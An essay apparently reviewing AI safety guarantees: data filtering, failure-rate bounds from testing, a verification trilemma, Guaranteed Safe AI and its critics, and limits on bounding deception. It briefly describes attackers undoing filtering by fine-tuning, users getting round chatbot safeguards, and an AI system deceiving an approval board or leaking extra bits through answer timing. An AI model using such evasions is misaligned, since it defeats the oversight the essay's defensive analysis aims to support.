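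Filtering failed when the test supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a language model's help, and the filtered models did well when given a research abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking still worked in this test, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little danger. This argument is weaker if the attacker needs the model to explain the passage.

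These results do not give a sound bound on the worst case. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might recover more, so their tests show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what they found. An attacker could easily run a few thousand more steps, though the researchers think good data would be harder to get, since the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were also small by current standards and less capable than others of their size.

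The experiment still counts against the claim that nobody can analyze a network's hazards before training it. The researchers chose what to remove and predicted, without calculating any of the weights, that the trained models would lack that knowledge. When they tested the models, the prediction was largely correct.

Filtering training data seems to remove tendencies less well than it removes knowledge. Two other groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. If that is right, removing every example of lying from the data would not reliably produce an honest model.

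### Testing without a failure

Developers can get a numerical bound on almost any behavior they can recognize, but only after training. Suppose a trained model fails with some unknown probability *p*. The chance that it passes 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the 95 percent upper limit, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

If the true failure rate were above 0.1 percent, there would have been a more than 95 percent chance that the trials produced at least one failure. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or on whether its computation has a shortcut.

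*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure, so the test supports the conclusion with only about 63 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles.

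Even a correct limit on the failure rate may not last, because it applies only to the distribution of cases from which the trials came. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the cars would then face situations unlike those in the test. The limit also requires the trials to be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of the same prompt are not, and it requires someone to recognize every failure.

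A hostile user doesn't draw prompts from the test distribution. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even after months of evaluation.

Developers sometimes try to lower the limit by adding a second safeguard. If two detectors each miss one attack in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss only one attack in a million. But detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same attacks, and in the worst case the second adds nothing.

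### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no method of checking alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two are possible. A sound method approves no misaligned system, a complete one rejects no aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time. She illustrates the three possible pairs with a simple classifier, which takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold *θ*. The classifier counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 for at least 95 percent of inputs.

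| Property given up | General method | Agarwal's version for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers | Try every fraction between 0 and 1, which takes forever |
| Completeness | Ranges carried through the network | Certify a limited region and leave the rest uncertified |
| Soundness | Scores on tests or a reward model | Always answer "aligned", even when *θ* is 0.99 |

She supports the trilemma with two theorems. One relies on the hardness of verifying networks, a problem that is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The other is about evidence. A classifier with *θ* = 0.04 is aligned and one with *θ* = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between those values. A checker that tries only inputs outside that range can't tell them apart. If it approves both, it isn't sound, and if it rejects both, it isn't complete.

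The example doesn't support the theorem, because a checker that can read *θ* needs no test inputs. It compares *θ* with 0.05, which takes one step and always gives the right answer. So for this classifier, a single method is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, but her proof assumes that the checker can only try inputs and observe outputs.

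Even a checker with that restriction can do very well here by testing the input 0.05. The output is 1 if *θ* is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the checker is wrong only about a classifier whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's estimate of how many systems a checker must miss allows someone to move the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the checker has chosen its inputs, but in practice the boundary would be known before the inputs were chosen.

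The trilemma still holds for some kinds of system. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, the first theorem alone implies that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks. If they did have fast solutions, a checker that reads the weights could verify any ReLU network exactly and quickly over a bounded range of inputs. Agarwal's claim that the lack of evidence would remain an obstacle even then is therefore false for such a checker.

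Agarwal also tested how much a sound and tractable method can prove. She trained a network with 2 inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. She then took ten boxes of increasing size within that region and carried each box's input ranges through the network to get bounds on the output. The method certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region but was inconclusive for those covering 64 percent or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

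This shows how quickly a simple over-approximation can become useless, but it isn't evidence that certification is impossible. Agarwal reports that the network was right on 95 percent of a grid of points, so it may break the rule in part of the region, in which case no sound method could certify the whole region. If it follows the rule throughout, the usual remedy is to divide the region into smaller boxes, each of which gives a tighter range. This takes little compute with two inputs, but with thousands the number of boxes becomes unmanageable, which is one reason current verifiers struggle with large networks.

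Agarwal's practical advice doesn't depend on the faulty example. She recommends that anyone making a safety claim specify which property the method gives up and which inputs the claim covers. She cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, so the figure gives no bound for other prompts.

### Guarantees about the world

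A bound on a network's output is useful only if people know which outputs are dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach that also covers effects on the world. It requires a world model that describes what each output could lead to, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that, if the world model is correct, the system meets the specification. Like Melo and colleagues' output filter, the verifier can check individual outputs before they take effect, whatever network produced them.

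A world model can account for people without predicting exactly what they will do. It can over-approximate their behavior by allowing a range of possible actions, and the safety proof must then hold for all of them. For example, the model for a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 meters per second. A pedestrian 12 meters from the car's path then needs at least four seconds to reach it, so the car can pass safely if it clears the spot sooner. The proof holds whichever way the pedestrian goes, but it no longer applies if the pedestrian runs faster than 3 meters per second.

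Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably stays safe for *n* steps in the model will stay safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the probability of staying safe is at least 90 percent over 100 steps, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 37 percent over 1,000 steps. A long-running system therefore needs either a very accurate model or frequent new checks.

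Dickson considers this far too optimistic. His example is the *Perseverance* rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would break. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. He expects proofs about AI to have the same limitation and to cover a simplified model of the world for short periods.

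He also misstates what Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove. He writes that advocates of their approach mostly expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected in a comment that the specification can allow some probability of harm. The paper supports this objection, since its definition of a guarantee includes an upper limit on the probability of failure.

### Three ways to check a DNA sequence

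The disagreement is clearest for machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such biological specifications are far beyond current science.

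Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. Similarly, she says, showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to show that no protein the virus can make would let it in by pairing with a protein on the surface of human cells. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells.

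Her example uses over-approximation correctly in principle, but the check as she describes it may not be sound. Some viruses use several proteins together to enter cells. Herpes simplex, for instance, needs four, so a check that considers one pair at a time might miss it. A sequence could also do harm without infecting human cells. An over-approximation is safe only if it includes every dangerous case, and in biology it is hard to know that it does.

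In the discussion that followed, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, described a much simpler method. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else, treating every unlisted sequence as dangerous. The proof then concerns only the machine and its list, and no one has to simulate a virus. But a scientist with a new and harmless sequence must wait for approval, and the method is only as reliable as the board's judgment. The method works no matter how clever or unpredictable the AI system requesting the sequence is, provided the system can't tamper with the machine or deceive the board.

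Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Any certificate has this problem, and better mathematics can't solve it. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

### Backup controllers and the limits of the proposal

Ammann describes another design that excludes a hazard without predicting what a learned system will do. A learned controller runs a machine, with a simpler, well-understood controller as a backup. Before each action, a verifier checks whether the backup could still return the machine to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. Engineers can design this system before anyone trains the learned controller. They need a backup they can trust and a reliable model of the machine for the next few steps, but they don't need to know the learned controller's weights.

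She also recommends monitoring the system after deployment and switching to a safer mode if events depart from the world model. Hatfield-Dodds commented that this would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while the world model is correct, and monitoring can reveal when it no longer is.

His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show why it matters. Ammann accepts much of his point about feasibility. She considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason about the weights of large models.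 But she argues that proofs in narrow domains would still matter, because secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do.

Faster theorem provers may not close this gap. Ammann reported in early 2025 that AI systems' success rate on one formal mathematics benchmark had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year, and she expects AI to help people write world models too. Dickson accepts that AI will likely help with proofs, but he doubts that it will soon help enough with modeling and specification, which he considers harder.

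### Why deception is hard to bound

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the learned algorithm and wrote it as a short Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. They could write this proof only after training, and it covers the extracted program rather than the network. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition.

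Deception has no such definition. If we define it as stating something false, we count honest mistakes and miss statements that are true but misleading, such as a company report that mentions only its good years. Dickson makes the same point about genuine photographs, which can spread misinformation when presented out of context. We could instead require that the system never state what it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule of this kind for harmful advice and point out that it requires a reliable way to extract a system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands the network.

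Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system trained or selected to score well on the substitute may find ways to satisfy it that defeat its purpose. For example, if the check counts false statements, a system can still mislead with carefully chosen true ones. O'Brien and colleagues use an existing set of questions as their target instead of defining dangerous knowledge themselves, and they acknowledge that a real deployment would have to deal with gray areas.

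Even a perfect definition of deception would depend on more than the network. Suppose a model tells a driver that a bridge is open. The statement is helpful until a flood washes the bridge away, and then it is dangerous. The prompt, weights and output are the same before and after the flood, so examining the network could not distinguish the two cases. "Never misleads anyone" is therefore not a semantic property of a program, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it unless someone adds the state of the world to the program's input.

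A checker could over-approximate by blocking every statement that would mislead some listener in some possible situation, but it would then block "the bridge is open" and nearly everything else worth saying. It fails because it has too little information about the world to separate the safe statements from the dangerous ones. Undecidability doesn't cause this failure, and a faster computer wouldn't fix it.

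Manipulation also depends on the person who reads the output. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A partial answer in her essay is to restrict what the system can communicate. Suppose an AI system may only submit solutions to a formal problem, each with a proof that the solution is correct and unique. The system can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A free-form answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey up to about 15,600 bits, which leaves much more room for persuasion.

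Another commenter proposed a rule along these lines, that people are safe from manipulation if they receive fewer than some number of bits, but said nobody knows the right number. The commenter also noted that a system might send extra information by varying how long it takes to answer. The restriction excludes most of what people use language models for, since a request for advice or an explanation has no single provably correct answer.
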